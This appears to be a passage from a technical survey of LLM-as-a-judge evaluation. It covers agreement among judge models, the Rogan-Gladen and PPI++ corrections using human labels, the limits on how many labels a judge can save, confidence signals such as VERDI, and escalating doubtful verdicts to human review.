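On the first two rubrics, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much. On the third, which has requirements a rater can verify, they agreed with people 88% as much. The judges seem to share a standard for language and hallucinations that differs from people's.

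Averaging more judges removes their individual noise but keeps whatever they have in common. For task requirements, the average of two judges matched the other raters slightly better than a single person did. For the other two rubrics, Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of judges would reach a single person's level. The gap is small, though: they extrapolate correlations of roughly 0.40 and 0.43 for an unlimited panel, compared with 0.43 and 0.44 for one person. Their conclusion is too strong for an extrapolation from only five judges, but it would still take a very large panel to do about as well as one extra human rater.

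Unanimous verdicts are more trustworthy on some tasks than others. In the Amazon study, an expert found no errors in 100 labels on which all 21 configurations agreed. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, unanimous verdicts matched the human label 99.1% of the time. Kohli's figure for ambiguous sentences was lower, at 90.9%. Accuracy on those sentences fell to 63.1% when at least one judge disagreed, so disagreement was still a useful warning.

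A vote can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median rating of three of the more expensive language models on 83 items that the decision model Jev had rated wrongly with high confidence. The median matched Jev's wrong rating on 82 of them, though some of the human labels used to mark those ratings wrong are disputable.

A shared bias can also affect a whole set of scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 to grade ten models' diagnoses of hospital patients. The three judges agreed so closely that using the mean or the median of their scores made little difference, but they were consistently stricter than panels of human experts. The researchers discovered this by comparing the judges with 300 expert scores, which they then used to calibrate the results.

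## Correcting judge scores with human labels

A judge's pass rate equals the share of good answers only if the judge makes no errors or its wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out. An evaluator who knows how often the judge passes bad answers and fails good ones can calculate the true share from the pass rate. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends that correction for language-model judges.

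### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let θ be the graded model's true accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that are good. Let q₁ be the judge's sensitivity, q₀ its specificity and p its pass rate. The judge passes a share q₁ of the good answers and a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones:

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

p = θ × J + (1 − q₀), where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1

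J is Youden's J. Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / J

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, close to the values Jain and colleagues found for lenient judges. Good answers that pass make up 0.60 × 0.96 = 57.6% of all answers, and bad answers that pass make up 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%, so the pass rate is 87.6%. The correction gives (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21 = 60%, which is the true share of good answers.

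Because J is only 0.21, the correction multiplies differences in the pass rate by about 4.8, so an error of one point in the pass rate moves the estimate by 4.8 points. A very weak model could easily get a pass rate of 74% by chance, which would give a negative accuracy.

The judge's error rates also have to be estimated, usually from a calibration set of answers with both a human label and a verdict. Suppose people label 200 of the model's answers and the judge grades another 1,000. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of about ±23 percentage points around the corrected 60%. The 200 human labels alone would give ±7 points, so the evaluator would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

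Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculated when the correction works better than measuring accuracy directly from the same human labels. In the most favourable case, with unlimited verdicts and a graded model that is right half the time, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be at least about 85%. If both are 90%, the correction is better only when the graded model's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

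The correction removed nearly all the bias from the win rates GPT-4.1-mini assigned to six chatbots on Chatbot Arena. Across 100 random splits of the data, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But their average width was 18 to 27 percentage points, too wide to separate most neighbours on a leaderboard.

### Using one model's error rates for another

An evaluator can use fewer human labels by measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for other models, but only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every model's answers. Family preference, preference leakage and shared mistakes can make these rates differ between models.

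Suppose a second model is also right 60% of the time, but the judge passes 85% of its wrong answers instead of 75% (a specificity of 0.15 instead of 0.25). The second model's pass rate is 57.6% + 0.40 × 85% = 91.6%, four points above the first model's. Correcting it with the judge's error rates on the first model gives (0.916 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 79%. The correction increased a false lead of four points to 19. Using the judge's error rates on the second model would have given 60%.

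Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error:

error = (θ × Δq₁ − (1 − θ) × Δq₀) / J

Here θ is the second model's accuracy, Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the differences in sensitivity and specificity (second model minus first), and J is the value for the first model. In the example, the error is 0.40 × 0.10 / 0.21, or 19 percentage points. Any method that reuses error rates this way has to divide by J to undo the shrinking of true differences.

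In Fiedler's simulations, one model was five points better than the other. When the judge's J was 0.3 on the first model's answers and 0.6 on the second's, the shared correction estimated the difference less accurately than the raw pass rates did, and its intervals missed the true difference more often.

The same thing happened with real data from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, after Fiedler had removed the final answer letter. The answer key showed whether each answer was correct. In biology, Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen on 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma 3. The table shows the estimated lead, with 95% intervals:

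| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

The raw pass rates already favoured the wrong model, and using the same correction for both models made that error two to three times as large. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Qwen's error rates imply that the judge almost never fails a right answer, so a correction based on them counts the right answers it rejected from Gemma 3 as wrong. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but J was so low for Gemma 3 that the intervals were about 100 points wide.

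### Whether lineage explains the reversal

Both judges separated right from wrong answers less well for Gemma 3 than for Qwen. The Gemma judge's J was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen, while Mistral Large's was 0.09 and 0.38. Because Mistral Large showed the same pattern, the Gemma judge's lower J on Gemma 3 does not need shared lineage to explain it. Both judges also passed 74.6% of Gemma 3's right answers. Family preference should have made the Gemma judge more generous to Gemma 3 than Mistral Large was, but its raw gap between the two models was only 1.2 points more favourable to Gemma 3, well within the margin of error.

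The cause is therefore probably Gemma 3's answers, not its relation to the judge. One possible explanation is that Gemma 3 often reached the right letter with incomplete reasoning. The judges had to check whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, so a judge that followed its instructions would fail those answers. The answer key covers only the final letter, so Fiedler's analysis would count each of these failures as the judge's mistake.

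### Checking whether error rates can be shared

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, ΔJ. A clear difference, as in biology, is a good reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but the lack of a clear difference is not enough to justify sharing them. In mathematics, the intervals for ΔJ included zero for both judges and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

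ΔJ can also miss favouritism. A judge that is more generous to one model passes more of that model's good answers and more of its bad ones, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. If both change by five points, J stays the same, but the pass rate rises by five points. With a J of 0.65, the shared correction would turn that rise into a false lead of 7.7 points.

Something similar happened in engineering. Mistral Large caught 63.7% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 79.6% of Qwen's, while its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma 3. The difference in specificity was clear, but the interval for ΔJ still included zero. The shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points when its true lead was 1.2. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have shown the problem more clearly.

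A comparison of raw judge scores can be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72.3% of Gemma 3's answers and 69.8% of Qwen's, although only 33.4% and 30.8% were correct. The 2.5-point gap between its scores was close to the true gap of 2.6 points because it overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points, and the two errors cancelled.

Jain and colleagues took six models whose feedback experts had graded in full, fitted a regression to the human labels for some of them, and used it to correct the judges' scores for the others. With five labelled models, the largest error was 1.2 percentage points, half that of the best vote among judges. But the method was tested on only one narrow task, and it needs complete labels for several models before it can reduce the labelling needed for others.

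### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for luck in which answers people happened to label. The tuned version, PPI++, has four steps:

1. People label a random sample of the graded model's answers.
2. The judge grades the same sample and all the remaining answers.
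3. The evaluator subtracts the judge's pass rate on the sample from its pass rate on the rest.
4. The evaluator multiplies this difference by a weight, λ, and adds it to the share of good answers in the human-labelled sample.

estimate = human share + λ × (pass rate on the rest − pass rate on the sample)

Suppose people label 100 answers and find 60 good, while the judge passes 64 of the same 100. The judge passes 68% of the other 900, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average. If λ is 0.61, the estimate is 60% + 0.61 × (68% − 64%) ≈ 62.4%. The judge's bias affects both pass rates equally, apart from chance, so it cancels in the subtraction.

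The best λ depends on how closely verdicts follow human labels:

λ = (covariance of verdicts and labels / variance of verdicts) × N / (N + n)

Here n is the number of labelled answers and N is the number of unlabelled ones. If the judge passes 54 of the 60 good answers, as in the first section's table, the covariance is 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.64 = 0.156 and the variance is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.230. Their ratio is 0.68, and multiplying it by 900 / 1,000 gives a λ of 0.61. The original form of PPI always sets λ to 1. In simulations in *PPI++* (2023), the tuned version behaved much like the original when predictions were accurate and much like using human labels alone when they were noisy.

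The table compares the two corrections for a model with a true accuracy of 60%, using 200 human labels and 1,000 further verdicts. The figures are approximate 95% margins of error, calculated from the published variance formulas. The 200 human labels alone give a margin of ±6.8 points.

| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ | Human labels needed to match PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
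| 96% and 25% | ±22.8 | ±6.5 | 218 |
| 90% and 75% | ±8.9 | ±5.4 | 316 |
| 95% and 95% | ±4.8 | ±3.9 | 606 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples, even the original PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge with a positive J. With the best λ, PPI++ is as precise as any method can be in this setting. Rogan-Gladen is less precise because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, although labels from a random sample also measure the model's accuracy directly.

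Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes for calibration, or 41 to 49 per comparison. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. Intervals based on raw verdicts were narrow, but in several cases they never contained the true win rate.

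The comparison leaves out human votes alone. By the standard formula, 41 to 49 votes would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Evaluators also have to estimate λ from the labelled sample, as *No Free Lunch* (2025) discusses. PPI++ never does worse than human labels alone if λ is ideal, but a λ estimated from about 45 labels may be far from ideal.

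### What each correction costs in labels

PPI++ needs new human labels for each graded model. At 200 labels per model, ten models need 2,000 labels, while Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates needs 200. But an evaluator can't check whether the judge's error rates are similar enough to share without labelling answers from every model, so sharing them saves labels only in later evaluations, and only if the rates stay stable. Replacing the judge requires no new labels under either method, because the new judge can grade the answers that people have already labelled.

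Fiedler compared the methods with the same number of human labels. In biology, the shared correction used labels on about 240 answers from Qwen, and PPI++ split the same number between the two models. PPI++ ranked the better model first with both judges, but it estimated that model's lead at 14.9 and 13.7 points, when the true lead was 4.8. With Gemma 4 as judge, the intervals ran from 4.2 to 22.4 points. Doubling the labels narrowed the intervals but didn't bring the estimates much closer to the true lead.

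Fiedler attributes this to the judges' poor quality, but an unlucky calibration set is probably part of the reason. Judging from the widths of the published intervals, Gemma 3 was right on about 81% of the calibration questions and Qwen on about 67%, a gap of 14 points. With weak judges, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels (here, the answer key), so it reproduced that gap. Repeating the analysis with other random splits would show how much of the result was luck.

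Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the labelled answers are not typical of the new ones. Suppose 50% of the answers in an old calibration set are good, 60% are good in the new set, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are still 0.96 and 0.25. Rogan-Gladen gives 60% on average, but PPI++ gives about 51% because it treats the old set as a random sample of the new one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues choose Rogan-Gladen for this reason. If the error rates also depend on something measurable, such as answer length, they suggest correcting short and long answers separately and averaging the results.

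PPI++ is the better choice when the human labels come from a random sample of the graded model's own answers, while Rogan-Gladen is better with an old calibration set, provided that the judge's error rates haven't changed. A new model often changes both the share of good answers and the judge's error rates, and then neither method works without new labels.

### At most half the labels

Even the best correction saves few labels when the graded model is very good. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge no better than the graded model can at most halve the number of human labels needed. With unlimited verdicts, the labels are worth this many times their number:

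factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels. If the judge agrees with people on at least half the answers, but its agreement rate is no higher than the share of the model's answers that are good, then ρ² can't exceed 0.5 and the factor can't exceed 2.

The theorem also requires that labels and verdicts each have two possible values, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate be unbiased. It does not cover methods that model how labels and verdicts depend on the individual prompt. For judges that give probabilities instead of yes or no, the researchers prove a similar limit only for PPI++.

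A judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity shows why the limit exists. Combined with its scores, 100 human labels give as precise an estimate as about 510 labels alone when the graded model is right 60% of the time, but only about 180 when the model is right 95% of the time. Of 1,000 answers from the better model, 50 are bad. The judge fails about 48 of those and about 48 of the 950 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong.

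The limit applies when the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad answers or, by symmetry, good answers. The second case may occur on a benchmark that nearly every model fails. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the graded model could at best cut the number of labels needed to a quarter.

High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. If a judge passes 95% of answers at random, it agrees with people on 90.5% of the answers from a model that is right 95% of the time. Its pass rate is also correct on average. But its verdicts have no correlation with the labels, so J is zero, and adding the verdicts to 100 human labels makes the estimate no more precise than the 100 labels alone.

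In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the best possible factor stayed below 2 except when much stronger models judged Llama 2 7B on MMLU. It was often well below 2, even for some judges that were better than the graded model. The models tested are old, but the theorem also applies to newer ones.

The limit may not hold when grading is much easier than answering. For example, a judge with a correct answer key may grade 98% of answers correctly on an exam where the graded model gets only half the questions right. Far fewer human labels can then be enough, but people still need to check that the key is correct.

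### Which answers people should label

Both corrections can go wrong if people label only interesting answers, such as those on which several judges disagree. Such a sample contains too many difficult answers, so it misrepresents the model's accuracy and the judge's error rates. An evaluator can still label a larger share of some kinds of answer if each answer's chance of selection is known and each labeled answer is weighted by the inverse of that chance. An answer with a 10% chance counts ten times, and one with a 50% chance counts twice.

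The theorem assumes that every answer has an equal chance of being labeled, so unequal sampling can beat the factor of 2. For example, the judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity passes 90.5% of the answers from the model that is right 95% of the time, and nearly all the answers it passes are good. People could label 100 answers it passed and 100 it failed, then weight the two groups by their shares of the total. Those 200 labels would give an estimate as precise as about 1,050 random labels would, compared with about 360 under PPI++.

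This gain is fragile, though. Only about one in 360 of the passed answers is bad, so a sample of 100 would contain none about three times out of four. The evaluator might then conclude that the judge misses nothing and report too narrow an interval. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on strong models, a version of PPI that samples from separate groups rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than half, compared with ordinary sampling from such groups.

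Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest that evaluators using the Rogan-Gladen correction label a few answers first, then choose how many good and bad ones to add. Their rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are close to 100%. For the lenient judge in the first example, the rule would make 38% of the calibration answers bad, though about 60% would be better according to their variance formula. Choosing the mix also requires knowing which answers are bad before labelling them. Evaluators can write flawed answers on purpose, but a judge may catch planted flaws more or less often than real ones.

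*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects answers for people to label in order to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores. The method draws 20 random subsets, measures how the judge's scores correlate with those of other language models on each, and sends people the subset where that correlation is closest to its value on the full dataset. The average error was 18.7% lower than with one random subset, and the method needed 32.5% fewer human labels for the same accuracy.

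The savings matter when experts do the labelling, since an oncologist may cost up to $500 an hour. But *Metric Match* does not guarantee an unbiased estimate, and it relies on other models to choose a typical subset. If those models share the judge's mistakes, the subset can appear typical and still contain too few of the answers on which people would disagree with the judge.

### When people dispute the labels

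The Rogan-Gladen and PPI++ corrections both treat human labels as correct. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are good, but raters mislabel 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones at random. They will then label about 86% of the answers good. Either correction will converge to 86%, and adding labels will only narrow the interval around that wrong figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed way to settle disputes, and leave other cases to future work.

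Clear criteria can make that assumption more reasonable. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators checked 90 responses, each for one specific violation from a rubric, and agreed on 88.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.76. Agreement on overall preferences can be much lower. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs of raters agreed on which answer was better overall in 246 of 396 comparisons (62%), but on which was better on a single attribute in 1,003 of 1,087 (92%). Most of the cases came from a group marked by disagreement, so 62% is probably lower than usual. Still, the raters seem to have seen much the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently.

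More careful labelling can't resolve a disagreement about how much each quality of an answer matters, so the evaluator has to decide what the score should measure. If 60% of people would accept each of a model's answers, the model scores 100% by majority vote and 60% by average approval. One randomly chosen rater per answer is enough to estimate average approval without bias, so the evaluator can spend the budget on labelling more answers. A majority score needs several raters per answer, because in this example a single rater would reject, on average, 40% of the answers that the majority accepts.

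## How sure a verdict is

To identify verdicts that may be wrong, an evaluator needs the judge's confidence in each one, meaning the probability that the verdict is right. Correcting a model's average score for judge errors doesn't provide this. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right. For example, about 80 of 100 verdicts given at 80% confidence should be correct.

A judge can be calibrated and still have a biased average score. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of items and reports 80% confidence in every verdict. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if every error is a bad answer that it passed, its pass rate is 20 points too high. The confidence also doesn't help locate those errors, because it is the same for every verdict.

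AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. If three correct verdicts have confidences of 95%, 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 80% and 50%, the correct verdict has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Random confidence gives 0.5. Halving every confidence would ruin good calibration but leave AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences.

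### The probability of the verdict word

The most direct source of confidence is the log-probability of the word that states the verdict, such as "yes" or "no". It measures how predictable that word is after everything the judge has already written. If the judge has just concluded that a claim is fabricated, "no" is almost certain to follow, even if the conclusion is wrong.

Many evaluators can't get the log-probabilities behind a judge's verdict. Qi and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, Anthropic provided none for any Claude model, and OpenAI's reasoning models did not return them when reasoning was on. GPT-5.4 returned them only with reasoning off.

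Even when log-probabilities are available, they may give little information about how sure a verdict is. When GPT-4.1-mini gave its verdicts in JSON on three public benchmarks, 99.4% to 100% of the probabilities were above 0.999. Qi and colleagues argue that recalibration can't use such values. But AUROC on one of the benchmarks was 0.371, so the tiny remaining differences still contained information, though they tended to rank the verdicts in the wrong order. The same model's log-probabilities did better at Indeed, where AUROC was at least 0.70 on six of seven rubrics.

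### Confidence that the judge states

An evaluator can also ask the judge how confident it is. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared this stated confidence with log-probabilities on 490 pairs of answers. Answer A won 61% of the time when log-probabilities gave it an average chance of 98%, and 76% of the time when the judge stated an average chance of 88%. Both methods were overconfident, but the stated figure was much closer to the actual win rate.

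A judge model generates its stated confidence as text, without measuring its own error rate. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes earlier evidence on the value of these figures as mixed, and the figures often cluster on round numbers. In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026), 13 mostly small models assessed their own answers, and their average confidence was only half a percentage point higher when the assessment was right than when it was wrong. In 21 of 52 combinations of model and dataset, average confidence was higher when the assessment was wrong.

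Stronger judges are better at stating how sure they are. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had judges return a verdict and a probability for each possible label. The probabilities stated by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an AUROC of 0.894 on RewardBench and 0.907 on JudgeBench. Judges were still sometimes highly confident when they were wrong. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra stated a confidence of at least 90% in 25% of its errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 68% of its errors.

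A judge can be very confident even when the whole task is too hard for it. The researchers asked three judges whether 200 general responses contained hallucinations, without giving them a source to check. GPT-5.4 matched the human labels 56% of the time, but its average confidence was 96%. Some of those labels may be wrong, since a human check of another part of the dataset found many that the evidence didn't support. Even so, a well-calibrated judge would have been less confident.

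If a judge is overconfident but its more confident verdicts are more often right, an evaluator can recalibrate it on labelled items. A common method, temperature scaling, uses one number to push all the probabilities towards or away from the extremes. Li, Miao and colleagues tried it on Jev, the decision model that returns probabilities without text. The best setting made Jev more confident on RewardBench and less confident on JudgeBench and HaluEval, a set of factual questions with correct and hallucinated answers. On new items, recalibration improved the probabilities on HaluEval but made them slightly worse on the other two. A setting that suits one task may therefore not suit another, and a small labelled sample may not be enough to find a good setting even for the same task.

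Some researchers collect a judge's stated confidence but don't use it. In *Asking Back* (2026), Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues trained 63 small models on another model's outputs and used a judge to check whether the models had picked up a planted habit, such as ending with a follow-up question. The judge gave a confidence with each of 35,343 verdicts, but no published result uses it because, the researchers say, stated confidence is known to be poorly calibrated and only weakly related to correctness.

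That was a cautious choice, but they could have tested it. Three people labelled 200 of the responses, and the published error rates imply that the judge was wrong on about 19 of them, which is enough for a rough check of whether its confidence was lower on those.

### Agreement over repeated runs

Evaluators can also run a judge several times and treat the share of matching verdicts as its confidence.

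*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how misleading agreement can be when models answer questions. Fifty-three students each sampled 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with itself less often but was slightly more accurate. Across all models, prompts and benchmarks, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

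*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that the students wrote their own prompts and nobody logged the model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with one prompt and known versions. GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than the smaller model, and this time the two were equally accurate. The 48% error rate doesn't carry over to judges, because grading an answer can be easier or harder than producing one. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy in judges either, since the most consistent judge in Norman and colleagues' study also had the strongest position bias.

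Ding also shuffled the answer options. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content across the different orders on only 35% of questions, so some of its agreement came from the position of an option. For pairwise judges, swapping the order of the answers is therefore a more useful test than repeating the same prompt. *Jagged Judges* (2026) proposes challenging the judge to see whether it changes its verdict, although a judge may change a correct verdict under pressure.

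Repeated runs can still save money. Ding found that stopping once the answers had converged used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy.

### Signs in the written analysis

Qi and colleagues' method, VERDI, estimates confidence from the analysis the judge has already written, so it needs no log-probabilities and no extra calls. It works best with prompts that make the judge check claims one by one. The method extracts three signals:

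- **Step-verdict alignment** is the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that support its final verdict.
- **Claim-level margin** is the share of claims that fall on the majority side, for example verified rather than fabricated.
- **Evidence grounding score** is the share of the judge's quotations, weighted by length, that closely match the source document.

A logistic regression trained on human labels combines these with four simpler features: the length of the analysis and how many hedging words, negations and quotations it contains.

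Claim-level margin and step-verdict alignment can both make a correct verdict look doubtful merely because some of the claims were true. In the made-up résumé check described earlier, the judge verified two claims, found one fabricated and correctly answered NO. The claim-level margin is 2/3. The paper gives the same value for step-verdict alignment, but by its own definition the value should be 1/3, because only one of the three conclusions supports NO.

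The table shows AUROC for GPT-4.1-mini on three public benchmarks, in which the judge checked news summaries (SummEval), general claims (FEVER) and scientific claims (SciFact) against a source:

| Source of confidence | Judge calls | SummEval | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 1 | 0.371 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| Length of the analysis | 1 | 0.561 | 0.574 | not reported |
| Agreement over five samples | 5 | 0.652 | 0.582 | not reported |
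| VERDI | 1 | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.910 |

With GPT-5.4-mini, which hides its log-probabilities while reasoning, VERDI scored 0.755, 0.662 and 0.798.

VERDI beats the baselines partly because its regression learned from labels on the same dataset, while the baselines used no labels. The five-sample method also ran on only 500 items per benchmark. On the same 500 SummEval items, VERDI's lead over it is smaller, at 0.667 to 0.652. A regression trained on Indeed's data scored only 0.517 on SummEval, so a new task may need new labels.

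The three signals also contribute less than their prominence in the paper suggests. On Indeed's data, the four simple features alone scored 0.843, slightly more than all seven together (0.832). On FEVER, though, adding the three signals raised AUROC from 0.690 to 0.750.

VERDI doesn't win on every rubric. These are the AUROC values for GPT-4.1-mini at Indeed, leaving out two rubrics on which VERDI and log-probabilities were about equal:

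| Rubric | Log-probability | Stated confidence | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are any claims attributed to the candidate? | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Are the attributed claims accurate? | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
| Are the job details accurate? | 0.706 | not reported | 0.915 |
| Are the listed skills relevant? | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Does the text avoid overpromising? | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

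VERDI loses on the first and last rubrics, where the judge has less evidence to go through claim by claim. But the judge made only about 6 errors on the first and 19 on the last, so the size of these losses is uncertain. The 0.915 for job details is also hard to interpret because some of the human labels were out of date. VERDI gave low confidence to verdicts that contradicted these outdated labels, which raised its AUROC even though the verdicts were right.

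Qi and colleagues also calculated how many errors people could catch by reviewing only the doubtful verdicts. For three rubrics judged by GPT-5.4-mini, flagging 17% to 23% of verdicts caught 71% to 88% of the errors. On skill relevance, people would review about 82 of 369 verdicts to find 34 of the 43 errors. The researchers used the best threshold, apparently chosen on the same data, so flagging would probably catch a smaller share of the errors in new verdicts.

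VERDI misses errors when the judge's analysis is consistent but wrong. On FEVER, 59% of the judge's errors had a step-verdict alignment of at least 0.8. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) instead trains simple classifiers to estimate confidence from the judge's activations, which commercial providers don't expose.

### Whether judges abstain when they should

A judge can also express doubt by declining to give a verdict. In their study of German medical questions, Philipp and colleagues told physicians and judges to abstain if they lacked the expertise to grade an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall. These seven included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, which matched the physicians best and abstained on none of the 19,000 answers.

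Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' consensus on about 12% of the answers that all ten physicians graded, which is a reason for it to abstain sometimes. But an individual physician disagreed with the others' consensus about as often, and a model with broad medical knowledge may need to abstain less often than a specialist grading outside their field. A higher abstention rate also isn't necessarily better. The two weakest judges abstained most, on 6.4% and 4.2% of answers, and one of them abstained less on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

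Judges seem more likely to abstain when an item is visibly flawed. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) let judges of image-based answers write "N/A" for items that were unclear or impossible to assess. In one category of deliberately flawed items, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL did so about half the time. When judges did give a score, it was as unreliable as before.

### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

Because judges rarely abstain on their own, evaluators can set a confidence threshold, accept the verdicts above it and send the rest to people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) showed how to choose the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a guaranteed rate. On part of Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement. The paper's method, which starts with cheap judges and passes uncertain items to stronger ones, guaranteed over 80% agreement while accepting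 verdicts on almost 80% of items.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use a similar guarantee for factual questions. The evaluator runs the judge on a labelled sample and counts, for each possible threshold, the accepted verdicts m and the errors among them w. The true error rate is then, with 95% confidence, no higher than:

upper bound = the 95th percentile of a Beta(w + 1, m − w) distribution

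The evaluator picks the threshold that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the upper bound on the error rate below a chosen limit. If a threshold accepts 200 labelled verdicts and 10 are wrong, the observed error rate is 5% but the upper bound is about 8.3%, which meets a 10% limit but not a 5% one. Even with no errors, the evaluator would need at least 59 accepted verdicts to meet the 5% limit.

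A weak judge can meet any limit by accepting almost nothing. With a 5% limit, the four judges in the study accepted at most 2% of verdicts on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Letting an unsure judge search the web helped a lot. With a 20% limit, it raised the share of verdicts Qwen3-8B accepted from 7% to 82% on another set of questions.

The guarantee has several conditions:

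- New items must come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, including the same graded model. On one dataset with a 10% limit, Qwen3-8B accepted 87% of its verdicts on its own answers but only 6% of its verdicts on Llama-3.1-70B's.
- The labels must be right. In the main experiments, another language model produced them by comparing answers with a reference, so the guarantee covers agreement with that model.
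- The proof applies to thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs of thresholds for the best one. Badshah and colleagues offer a stricter version that corrects for this. In the main tests, average error rates stayed within the limit without it, but an average can hide individual runs that exceeded it.

The researchers didn't carry out the human review, so the study doesn't show how accurate the combined system would be. People may also find the doubtful items difficult.

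Sending only the uncertain cases to a stronger judge can cost less than using the stronger judge for every case. Li, Miao and colleagues accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the other 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of its cost. On two harder tasks, it matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6.

Neither kind of escalation catches errors that the first judge makes with full confidence. Among verdicts that Jev gave with at least 90% confidence, 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. Even if such errors were escalated, a second model might not catch them. Jev and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of 2,332 items where Jev was completely confident.

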